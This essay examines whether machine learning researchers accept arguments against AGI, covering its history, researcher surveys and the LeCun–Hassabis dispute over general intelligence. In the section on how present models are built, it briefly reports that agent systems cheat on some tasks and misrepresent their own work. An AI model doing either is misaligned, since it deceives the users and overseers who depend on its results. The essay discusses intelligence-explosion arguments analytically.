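# Are machine learning researchers persuaded by the arguments against artificial general intelligence?

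## What is claimed, and five ways to reject it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Several companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, say they intend to build it. Critics argue that these companies will fail, that the goal makes no sense, or that reaching it would change less than its promoters expect. The critics include philosophers, economists, and machine learning researchers, who are the people who do or publish research on systems that learn from data. Whether machine learning researchers as a group find the critics persuasive depends on the argument and on what "persuasive" means.

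Definitions of AGI vary. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, writes in its overview *AGI* that they share the idea of a hypothetical system that performs at or above human level on the vast majority of cognitive tasks. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic terms, as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed five levels, from "Emerging" to "Superhuman", and put the chatbots of the day on the lowest. METR's own usage is stricter than most because it requires expert-level work on projects that last months. A model that could do any one-hour office task but lost track of a three-month project might count as AGI under some of these definitions but would fail METR's test.

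Two further terms describe what might come after AGI. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that years of progress take months or less. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) focuses on a loop that runs through software alone, because a company can put a better model to work on research almost at once, while new chips take years to design and manufacture. Superintelligence could also arrive gradually, without an explosion, or it might never follow AGI.

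### From Turing's objections to Bostrom's book

The dispute is about as old as the electronic computer. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too meaningless to discuss, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

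He then answered nine objections. Three are now dated: that only God can confer a soul, that thinking machines would be too dreadful to contemplate, and that telepathy would let the interrogator identify the human player. Turing thought the statistical evidence for telepathy was overwhelming. Others are still in use. Critics inferred from Gödel's theorem that every machine faces questions it cannot answer, and assumed that human minds do not share this limit. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Ada Lovelace had written in 1842 that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Two more objections were that the nervous system is continuous, unlike a digital computer, and that no set of rules covers everything a person does. The remaining objection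 was a list of things no machine would ever do, such as fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream.

Turing replied to the catalogue by guessing where it came from. People had seen thousands of machines, each built for one narrow purpose and useless for any other, and had concluded that all machines must be like that. On Lovelace, he agreed with Douglas Hartree that her remark fitted the machines of her time but left open whether some machine could, in principle, learn. In both replies he was correcting a mistake that is still easy to make, which is to conclude that no machine can do something because existing machines cannot.

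A year later Turing warned that if a machine could think, it might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" (quoted in Wilks, 2019). In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, turned this worry into an argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

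Good's argument follows from the definition up to the word "unquestionably", but the intelligence explosion does not follow, because each improvement might be smaller than the last or take longer to find. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not appear within the twentieth century, which was wrong. He also thought it would probably be a very large artificial neural network that learned from reward and punishment and handled ordinary language well, which is surprisingly close to the design of current AI systems.

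The name came later. Its earliest known use is in Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races that described "advanced artificial general intelligence", together with molecular manufacturing, as a threat to the military balance, but the term spread from a different source. Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI", which he knew would annoy people. He asked friends for a better title, and Shane Legg, a former employee who went on to co-found DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel preferred it to "strong AI", which already had a meaning in philosophy and whose opposite, "weak AI", seemed rude to the builders of existing systems. He never took "general" literally, and conceded that no real-world intelligence would be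 totally general. The term has since acquired legal and financial consequences. A deal between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on what happens if OpenAI achieves AGI, according to a WIRED article excerpted in Briefly's *The Man Who Invented AGI*.

Good's argument reached a wide public through *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argues that just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, the fate of people would depend on a superintelligent machine, though people have the advantage of making the first move. He says on the first page that he places little weight on historical acceleration, although critics sometimes treat the book as an extrapolation of exponential curves. Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking praised the book. Wilks was less impressed and suspected that science fiction had helped to revive the idea.

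### How developers make present models

Much of the current argument concerns one method, the training of large language models. A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values called parameters. In training, software gives the network a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The software then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual continuation more probable, and repeats this over an enormous body of writing. The network learns rules of grammar and facts of geography to the extent that they help it predict the text, without anyone entering them by hand. OpenAI trained its first model of this type, GPT-1, on about 7,000 unpublished books, many of them romance, fantasy and adventure, then refined it on texts that included questions and answers from the website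 Quora, according to a WIRED profile excerpted in Longreads' *What OpenAI Really Wants* (2023).

Later models followed the same plan with far more computation, data and parameters. Increasing these to improve a model is called scaling, and METR attributes the large gains of recent years to scaling and better algorithms.

A network trained only to predict text continues whatever a user types, which is different from answering a question correctly. Developers therefore train it further on demonstrations by human experts and with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system according to the reward its actions receive. The reward can reflect what people prefer. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, models learn from whether their own attempts succeed, as Chan and colleagues describe.

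Turing had proposed a similar method, which was to build a simple "child machine" and educate it rather than program an adult mind. He had tried teaching one by reward and punishment, without much success. He saw that a teacher who can communicate only through rewards and punishments can convey no more information than the number of them given. Training a network to predict text provides more information, because every word acts as a small correction. Reinforcement learning can then start from a network that has already learned a great deal.

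The last ingredient is the agent, a model that works in a loop with tools. Ordinary software passes the model's output to a web browser or a program that runs code, returns the result to the model, and prompts it for the next step until the job is finished. Engineers call this software the harness. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, whereas in 2023 they managed only tasks of a few seconds. These systems still cheat on some tasks and misrepresent their own work on others.

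People disagree about how much of this counts as "present methods". The phrase usually covers large neural networks trained by prediction and then by reinforcement learning. At the World Science Festival, one critic of scaling argued that the harness, with its loops and conditionals, is old-fashioned symbolic AI, and that most recent progress has come from sources other than scaling. If an agent of this sort reached AGI, the critic could say that scaling alone had failed, and the developer could say that its methods had worked.

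### Five objections that people run together

One way to reject AGI is to deny that "general intelligence" is a coherent idea. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that people are specialists, good at what evolution required of them and hopeless at most other things. Its authors, who include the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, still want the field to aim for systems that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, so their rejection of AGI is not a prediction that AI's abilities will be modest.

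Other critics accept the idea of general intelligence but say that no machine can have it, even in principle. They point to consciousness, understanding, a living body, or a kind of mathematical insight that no program can reproduce. Most of Turing's nine objections are of this type. This is the most ambitious position a critic can take, because it needs a premise that covers every machine anyone could build.

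The claim that present methods will not reach AGI is much narrower. METR describes a split between people who expect a few more years of scaling to be enough and people who think fundamentally new approaches are necessary. A critic in the second group is predicting only that present methods will fall short. This doesn't imply a date for AGI, since somebody may find a better method next year or in fifty years.

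Another objection is that chips, electricity, data or money will run out first. This is hard to reconcile with the objection to current methods, because a shortage of computing power stops progress only if more computing power would have brought progress, which a critic who thinks scaling leads nowhere would deny. A critic can still combine the two objections in a milder form by arguing that present methods might eventually work, but are so inefficient that they would need more resources than the world can supply.

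Finally, a critic may accept the case for AGI but deny that superintelligence or social upheaval would quickly follow. B. V. Bowden argued roughly this on British television in 1962, when he said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if such a machine were possible, a machine at double the cost could probably be ultraintelligent. More substantial present-day versions hold that research may yield diminishing returns, experiments take time, and some tasks resist automation. Chan and colleagues, who think an intelligence explosion is possible, list all three as factors that could slow it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology", add that its effects will spread through the economy gradually, as electricity's did.

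An invented case shows how different these positions can be. Hanna trains robot arms at a university. She regards the brain as a physical system and sees no reason why an engineered system could not do whatever a brain does. She also thinks that large language models are the wrong approach. Her robots need thousands of trials to learn what a toddler picks up in a few, and she doubts that more text or more chips will fix that. If a survey asks whether scaling up present methods will produce AGI, she answers no. If it asks whether machines will ever match people at every intellectual task, she answers yes, and perhaps in her lifetime. A newspaper would misrepresent her if it cited her "no" under a headline about experts who think AGI impossible, as would a company that cited her "yes" in support of its current plans. Her position is essentially the one Hartree held more than seventy years ago.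 A language-model-based robot that learned a new skill from three examples would be evidence against her "no", but only an argument about all possible machines would count against her "yes".

### Three senses of "persuasive"

Hanna also illustrates the other ambiguity. Suppose that she gave up on language models after her own experiments failed, and read the well-known critics only afterwards. She agrees with their conclusion, and a survey would record that. Their argument counts as persuasive if the word means that researchers already agree, but not if it means that the argument changed her mind, because she held the view before she read it. To establish a change of mind, one needs to know what a researcher believed before and after reading the argument, or at least to have the researcher's own account of what caused the change.

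An argument can also be called persuasive if it ought to change minds, meaning that its premises are true or likely and support its conclusion. Judging this requires examining the argument itself. Information about researchers is no substitute, because they may accept a poor argument or never read a sound one.

Turing distinguished persuasion from proof in his own paper. Near the end, he compared a mind in which one idea sets off many more to an atomic pile above critical size, and asked whether a machine could be like that. He admitted that such passages proved nothing and called them "recitations tending to produce belief". He thought good evidence for his view would have to wait until someone could run the experiment at the end of the century. He also called it absurd to settle what "thinking" means with a Gallup poll, but a poll is the right way to find out what researchers already believe.

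## What surveys show researchers believe

Researchers have answered several polls about AGI or something close to it. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, or AAAI (2025), surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, report a survey they ran from University College London. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, present two surveys by AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that first collected such forecasts in 2016. The Forecasting Research Institute polled experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) and published the answers in June 2026 as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

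| Survey | Fieldwork | Respondents | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAAI | Published March 2025 | 475, of whom 67% in academia | How likely is "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI? | 76% unlikely or very unlikely |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 20 June to 22 July 2024 | 4,260 analysed | Agree or disagree: "artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable" | 51% agree, 24% disagree, 25% neither |
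| Grace and colleagues, tasks | 5 to 24 October 2023 | 1,714 of 2,778 | When could unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers? | 50% chance by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, occupations | 5 to 24 October 2023 | 774 of 2,778 | When could machines do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers? | 50% chance by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April and May 2026 | Experts and superforecasters | When will AI beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it does so this century? | Median expert 2050, median superforecaster 2047 |

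AI Impacts calls the milestone about tasks "high-level machine intelligence". It is more demanding than most definitions of AGI because it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper as well as better. The Forecasting Research Institute excluded jobs that are mainly physical and told its panel to assume that its milestone would be reached by 2100. Both choices should make the forecast earlier, yet its experts gave a slightly later year than the AI Impacts respondents had given two and a half years before. This shows that experts were still forecasting distant dates in 2026, but not that opinion has moved later, because the two surveys asked different people different questions.

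### Doubts about scaling

AAAI's result gives critics the most support, but only for the objection that present methods will fall short. Respondents who answered "unlikely" were judging one route to AGI, scaling up current approaches. Someone who expects AGI from today's neural networks plus one new idea, such as a way for a model to keep learning after training, could reasonably have given that answer. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, describes the finding too narrowly, because the question covered all current approaches.

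RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports a still larger majority from the same survey, with 84% saying they thought neural networks alone would not be enough. Many respondents wanted to add symbolic AI, the older approach in which programmers write explicit rules and logical relationships. When asked for the minimum share of symbolic techniques needed for human-level reasoning, 61.8% said at least half.

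That 61.8% majority is weaker evidence of researchers' views than it appears, because AAAI let respondents choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, so the majority amounts to roughly 160 people. Most of them said reasoning was relevant to their own research, and specialists in logic or planning have more reason than other researchers to think logic and planning matter.

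It is also unclear what respondents counted as symbolic. *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, a *Scientific American* article first published in *Nature*, includes programming languages such as Python among symbolic systems. By that definition, a language model that writes and runs a program is already partly symbolic, and there is no agreed way to measure how large that part is. Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, disagrees with the majority. He told *Nature* that adding hand-crafted symbolic parts is probably a mistake.

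The Decoder reports that 70% of the same respondents opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms exist, while 82% wanted public control of any AGI that private companies develop. O'Donovan and colleagues note that 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly. People can hold all these views without expecting AGI soon or at all.

### "Inevitable", with no date and no definition

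O'Donovan and colleagues reached a much broader population. They emailed 99,516 people chosen at random from those who had posted papers to a preprint server between January 2020 and February 2024 under artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, or language. The respondents include theorists, engineers who apply AI in other fields, and social scientists who study it. Three quarters said their job mostly involved AI.

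Just over half agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. The UCL team deliberately left AGI undefined and warned that the answers depend on what each person took it to mean. The word "inevitable" makes the answers harder still to interpret. Those who disagreed might include researchers who think AGI is possible but could be prevented by a war or a treaty, as well as those who believe no machine could ever think and those who find the term meaningless. The share who think AGI impossible is therefore probably smaller than 24%, although a few who reject the concept may have ticked "neither".

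Agreement that AGI is inevitable is vague in a different way, because it doesn't include a date. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2300 can both agree.

This is why the 51% does not contradict AAAI's 76%. Hanna, the roboticist who thinks language models are the wrong approach but expects machines to match people eventually, would have answered "unlikely" to AAAI and "agree" to UCL. If the same group had given both results, at least 27% of its members would have had to give both of her answers, since 76 and 51 add up to 127. The groups were different, so the real overlap is unknown, but her position is clearly not eccentric. The AAAI panel members who wrote the chapter on embodied AI, the study of agents with physical bodies, hold a similar view. They say that nobody can yet build such an agent with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks, but that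 there seem to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to doing so.

In the UCL survey, 10% of researchers who did not think AGI inevitable named hype as their greatest worry, compared with 2% of those who did. Existential risk or the alignment of AI with human interests was the greatest worry for 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable and 1% of those who did not. Believers in AGI's inevitability were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Opinions about AGI are therefore correlated with opinions about the industry, but the survey does not show which influences the other. Researchers may distrust AI companies because AGI seems an unrealistic goal, or doubt AGI because those companies promote it.

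### 2047 or 2116

The AI Impacts surveys estimate when researchers expect AI to reach certain milestones. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how many years it would take before a milestone was 10%, 50% and 90% likely to have been reached. They asked others how likely it was to be reached by three future dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. They then fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average curve for high-level machine intelligence crosses 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

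Researchers do not agree on 2047, as their individual curves spread widely around the average. A gamma distribution also has to reach 100% eventually, so a respondent who thinks such machines are impossible appears on the chart with a very late forecast. These surveys are therefore a poor way to count the people who would say "never".

The gap between 2047 and 2116 is harder to explain. A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as reading scans, making incisions and reassuring patients. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could presumably do surgery and every other job too. The date for occupations should then be close to the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. Gaps of more than sixty years also appeared in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so this result was not peculiar to one sample.

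Grace and colleagues say they do not know what caused the 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. They note that respondents who forecast occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about a specific job that is hard to automate may make full automation seem further away than the phrase "every task" does. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This may account for part of the gap, but seems unlikely to explain all of it.

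A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. People who were given fixed probabilities and asked for dates put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while people who were given fixed dates and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Most respondents evidently worked out an answer on the spot, and the wording influenced it. A company that cites 2047 and a critic who cites 2116 are quoting the same survey, and neither has a good reason to prefer their number.

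Changes over time are more informative, because AI Impacts repeated the same questions. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in the 2022 survey, then to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The date when all occupations could be automated moved later, from 2136 to 2164, and then earlier, to 2116. ChatGPT was released between the last two surveys. If the averages can move that far in a year, the 2023 figures are a weak guide to what researchers believe at the end of 2026.

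Some of the forecasts also now look inaccurate. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. Grace and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2024. AI systems have since proved theorems that had been open for decades. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the respondents' expertise in AI research is different from skill at forecasting.

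### Who answered, and who did not

The UCL team gives its response rate as 7.6%, while AI Impacts, in an *FAQ* defending its own methods, puts it at 4%. Both are right. The higher figure counts the 7,595 people who started the survey. Of those, 5,318 finished (5.3% of the people invited), and the team analysed 4,260 responses (4.3%). AI Impacts had a higher response rate in 2023, when 15% of about 20,000 researchers took part and 95% of those finished. It paid respondents, typically $50, and sent many reminders.

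A low response rate can skew a survey's results if people's opinions affect whether they reply. If researchers who think AGI is inevitable were twice as likely as everyone else to complete the UCL survey, a true figure of 34% would have appeared as 51%. There is no evidence that this happened, but O'Donovan and colleagues assume some self-selection, and they did not pay participants.

AI Impacts has done more to check whether the people who replied differ from those who did not. Its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and its staff looked up the demographic details of many people who had not replied. Women took part at about 66% of the average rate, and people who had studied as undergraduates in Asia at 84%. The latter group tended to expect high-level machine intelligence sooner, so correcting for their lower participation would make the forecast slightly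 earlier. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human machines might arrive, so it is unlikely that enthusiasts dominated the sample. These checks cannot detect differences of opinion between people who replied and people with the same background who did not.

The bigger problem with the AAAI survey is that respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. Only 31% answered those on embodied AI, and the panel members who summarised the answers warned of the resulting bias. If the AGI questions were also optional, the 76% covers only those who chose to answer them, who may number far fewer than 475. About a fifth of the full sample were students.

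### The dispute over the AI Impacts survey

The most prominent objections to the 2023 survey concern a different result, that half of respondents put the chance of AI causing human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, at 5% or more. These objections are also relevant to AGI because they raise doubts about asking researchers for this sort of prediction at all.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined an invitation to take the survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many questions were written from the perspective of people who expect AI to end in disaster. Some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubted that most respondents were analysing risks carefully, since they didn't have to justify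 their numbers.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey. He complained that the questions did not specify how extinction would happen, what the imagined AI could do, or when. He thought this vagueness distracted from more urgent problems.

O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treated researchers as people with privileged access to the future, and that asking for probabilities hides the uncertainty and variety of researchers' opinions. They also note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. Other critics pointed to funding from donors associated with effective altruism, a movement that ranks AI among the main threats to humanity. A reader replying to Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers unconcerned about AI had ignored the invitation.

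Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, has answered most of these criticisms. She says that funding for such work is easy to find and that much of it goes to paying respondents, which is done to reduce bias. Her best evidence against self-selection comes from respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate for extinction or a comparable disaster was also 5%, so people already worried about AI cannot have produced the headline figure.

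That is a good reply to the charge of a skewed sample, but it also gives Dietterich some support. If people who had hardly considered the subject gave the same number as everyone else, the number may reflect a quick guess more than any analysis. Grace claims little more than that, but she argues that even rough guesses are useful, because they refute the common assumption that nobody who works on AI is worried, and because governments have to act on some guess about the future anyway.

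The objection about assuming high-level machine intelligence is weaker when applied to the forecast dates. Grace and colleagues imposed that assumption when they asked about consequences, but when they asked about timing, respondents could put the milestone as far away as they liked. Van Erven's complaint about vagueness applies better to the dates, and the 69-year gap is the strongest evidence for it.

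The UCL method avoids false precision about probabilities by asking researchers for their single top worry about AI, but it doesn't show what else worries them. O'Donovan and colleagues found that about 3% named existential risk, and concluded that researchers see AI more as a normal technology than as a potential superintelligence. But a researcher can worry most about misinformation and still put the chance of extinction at 10%.

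### Agreement without reasons

These percentages don't show which argument, if any, led respondents to agree. One UCL respondent came close to giving a reason, worrying that people fail to see current AI as "a fancy description of various statistical methods", but that is a conclusion about present systems, given without the reasoning behind it.

AI Impacts came closer to measuring persuasion when it asked respondents to assess a specific argument, a modern version of Good's. According to this argument, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up further improvements, and technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, when asked how likely this was to be broadly correct, the median respondent chose "even chance", meaning 41% to 60%.

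Respondents were more cautious about the outcome itself. In 2023, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI vastly better than humans at all professions would exist within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance within thirty. Grace and colleagues conclude that the typical participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but took the possibility seriously. They did not ask what respondents had thought before reading the argument, so their results do not show whether the argument changed anyone's mind.

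## The argument that general intelligence is not a coherent idea

A researcher who considers "artificial general intelligence" a meaningless phrase had no good way to answer any of these surveys. Yann LeCun is the best-known researcher of this kind. In December 2025 he said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. People use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, he argued, and human intelligence is highly specialised. Two months later he and three co-authors made the case at length in their paper on Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. The argument that Goldfeder and colleagues give there has four steps:

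1. People are specialists, good mainly at what evolution required of them.
2. A definition of AGI that takes human ability as its standard therefore describes something that is not general.
3. A definition that covered every possible task would describe something nobody could build with finite resources.
4. AGI is therefore either misnamed or impossible, and researchers should aim for systems that quickly learn new and important tasks.

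### Why a chess champion might be bad at chess

The main evidence that people are specialists is that Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player in history, plays much worse than the best computer programs. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that writing a program to beat him is no longer particularly difficult, and they conclude that he is good at chess only by the standards of other people, who are bad at it. LeCun said on the podcast that people are bad at chess because a strong player has to search through a huge number of possible continuations, and brains lack the speed and memory to do that.

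The example shows that people play far below the best possible standard. It is weaker evidence that they are not general, because breadth does not require excellence. A family doctor knows less about the heart than a cardiologist but is still the more general doctor.

Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, that human intelligence is general because people can train for any job, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They answer that people adapt well only to the kinds of tasks they evolved to handle, and they cite Carlsen as evidence that even the most successful training achieves little outside that range.

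They then sort existing definitions of AGI by whether the AI must be able to do tasks as soon as it is switched on or only to learn them, and by which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. The difference between doing and learning matters a lot in practice. According to The Decoder, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini program, says he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago, but that they still cannot learn from experience.

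Goldfeder and colleagues also require a definition to be feasible, internally consistent and possible to assess. They list seven definitions and judge that none meets all their requirements. Only six of the seven are distinct, because OpenAI's wording appears twice, once under the wrong name. They find a different fault with it each time.

### The no free lunch theorem

The claim that nobody could build a truly general system rests partly on the no free lunch theorem. In Goldfeder and colleagues' summary, the theorem is that no general-purpose learning algorithm works best on every problem. *The No Free Lunch Theorem* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives a more exact version, which David Wolpert proved in 1996. If the task is to sort examples into two classes and every possible problem is equally likely, every learner averages 50% accuracy on examples it has not seen.

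A small example shows why. Suppose an input consists of three bits, so there are eight possible inputs, from 000 to 111. An unknown rule labels each input 0 or 1. A learner sees the labels of six inputs and has to guess the labels of the other two, 110 and 111. In the six it has seen, the label always equals the first bit. Four rules fit this evidence, because each missing label could be 0 or 1. The table compares a learner that continues the pattern, guessing 1 for both, with a contrary learner that guesses 0 for both.

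| True labels of 110 and 111 | Score of the learner that continues the pattern | Score of the contrary learner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 and 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0 and 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0 and 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

Every other pair of guesses also averages 50%. If all four rules are equally likely, the six known labels contain no information about the two missing ones.

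This calculation applies equally to specialized systems. A program designed only to predict protein shapes would also average 50% over all possible problems. It does better than chance on proteins because its designers knew which problems it would face and built in suitable assumptions. Such assumptions can also help a broad system if the problems it will face have something in common.

Goldblum and colleagues argue that real problems share a kind of simplicity, in that their data have low Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A very short program can output a million zeros, but the shortest program that outputs the results of a million coin tosses is almost certainly about as long as the list of results. Most possible data are like the coin tosses, since at most one string of bits in 512 has a program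 ten or more bits shorter than the string. Averaging over all possible problems therefore means averaging almost entirely over noise, from which nobody could learn anything.

Giving simple rules more weight changes the result. In the three-bit case, suppose "copy the first bit" has a 70% chance of being the true rule and the other three rules have 10% each. The learner that continues the pattern now scores 80% on average and the contrary learner 20%.

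Goldblum and colleagues tested whether one design can exploit the simplicity of very different problems. They turned each row in tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into an image with one pixel for each column, then trained a type of network designed for photographs on these images. It predicted well, although the positions of the pixels meant nothing. They also found that the language model GPT-3 gives exponentially lower probability to number sequences that need longer formulas, and that even an untrained network of the same family gives simple sequences higher probability. They conclude that the theorem "should play no part" in debates about how to build models.

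This is a strong reply to the use of the theorem against AGI, though it does not show that any existing network is general enough. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that transformers, the networks behind current language models, do a limited amount of computation on each input and fail at some simple problems with a recursive structure. Their evidence also comes from datasets that somebody thought worth collecting, which may be more orderly than the world at large, although they reflect the kinds of problem that people want AI to solve.

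Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that general intelligence is infeasible on grounds that do not depend on the theorem. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each task approaches zero. This assumes that each task needs its own share of energy, but a child who learns to read does not have to learn again for recipes, contracts and train timetables. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure, but add that it can do harm when they compete for the same parameters. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how much covering more tasks reduces performance, and the answer will probably differ from one pair of tasks to another.

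### General or universal

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X to LeCun's podcast remarks. He wrote that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" because he was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it is learning. By "general" he meant that the system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and current AI models as approximations of a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that can carry out any step-by-step procedure.

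Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have neither kind of intelligence. Even if a brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they do not think is obvious, its memory, time and attention are finite, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The number of possible rules grows fast enough to support this claim. There were 256 in the three-bit case, but with inputs of a hundred bits there are 2 to the power of 2<sup>100</sup>, and writing down a typical one would take about 10<sup>30</sup> bits.

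Neither standard helps much in deciding what is general. Any computer people could ever build would also cover a negligible fraction of those rules, so the fraction cannot distinguish a person from a pocket calculator. Hassabis's standard, by contrast, is too easy to meet, because an ordinary laptop would qualify if it had unlimited time and memory and a suitable learning program.

Hassabis had a better argument, that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Anyone who thinks people adapt only to tasks they evolved to handle has to describe those tasks so broadly, as planning or spatial reasoning for example, that they include aircraft design. A creature with abilities that broad is general in the ordinary sense of the word.

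By this stage the two men disagree mainly about vocabulary. Both accept that finite systems specialise and that people can learn a great deal. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, both also said that large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" AGI (Fortune, 2026). Hassabis has since said that AGI is possible within five years, while LeCun calls predictions of AGI in a year or two delusional. Their disagreement over the word "general" does not explain the difference between those forecasts.

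### Four definitions

For the word "general" to be useful, someone has to choose a range of tasks between everything computable and whatever people are good at. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) uses the broadest range. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) focuses on learning. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) and *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compare AI with people.

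| Source | What counts | Range of tasks | Fault found by Goldfeder and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legg and Hutter | Achieving goals | Every computable environment | Not feasible |
| Chollet | Acquiring new skills efficiently | A stated range, with human abilities as the reference | Not consistent |
| Morris and colleagues | Performance, ranked against skilled adults | A wide range of tasks | Not feasible |
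| Hendrycks and colleagues | Performance on tests of human cognition | Ten areas of mental ability, none of them physical | Not consistent |

Legg and Hutter's definition is a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)

π is the agent, μ is an environment, V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which is at most 1, and K is Kolmogorov complexity. The score sums this reward over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. The no free lunch theorem assumes equal weights, so it does not apply here.

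Critics can still reject the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 paper on prediction with missing data, does not accept Legg and Hutter's appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis. The definition is also hard to turn into a test, because a computer can approach the true score but never finish calculating it, as Legg and Veness concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). But the charge that the definition is infeasible seems mistaken, since Legg and Hutter proposed a scale, and a scale can be useful even if nothing ever reaches the top. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, treats progress in AI as a rise in a hypothetical Legg-Hutter score.

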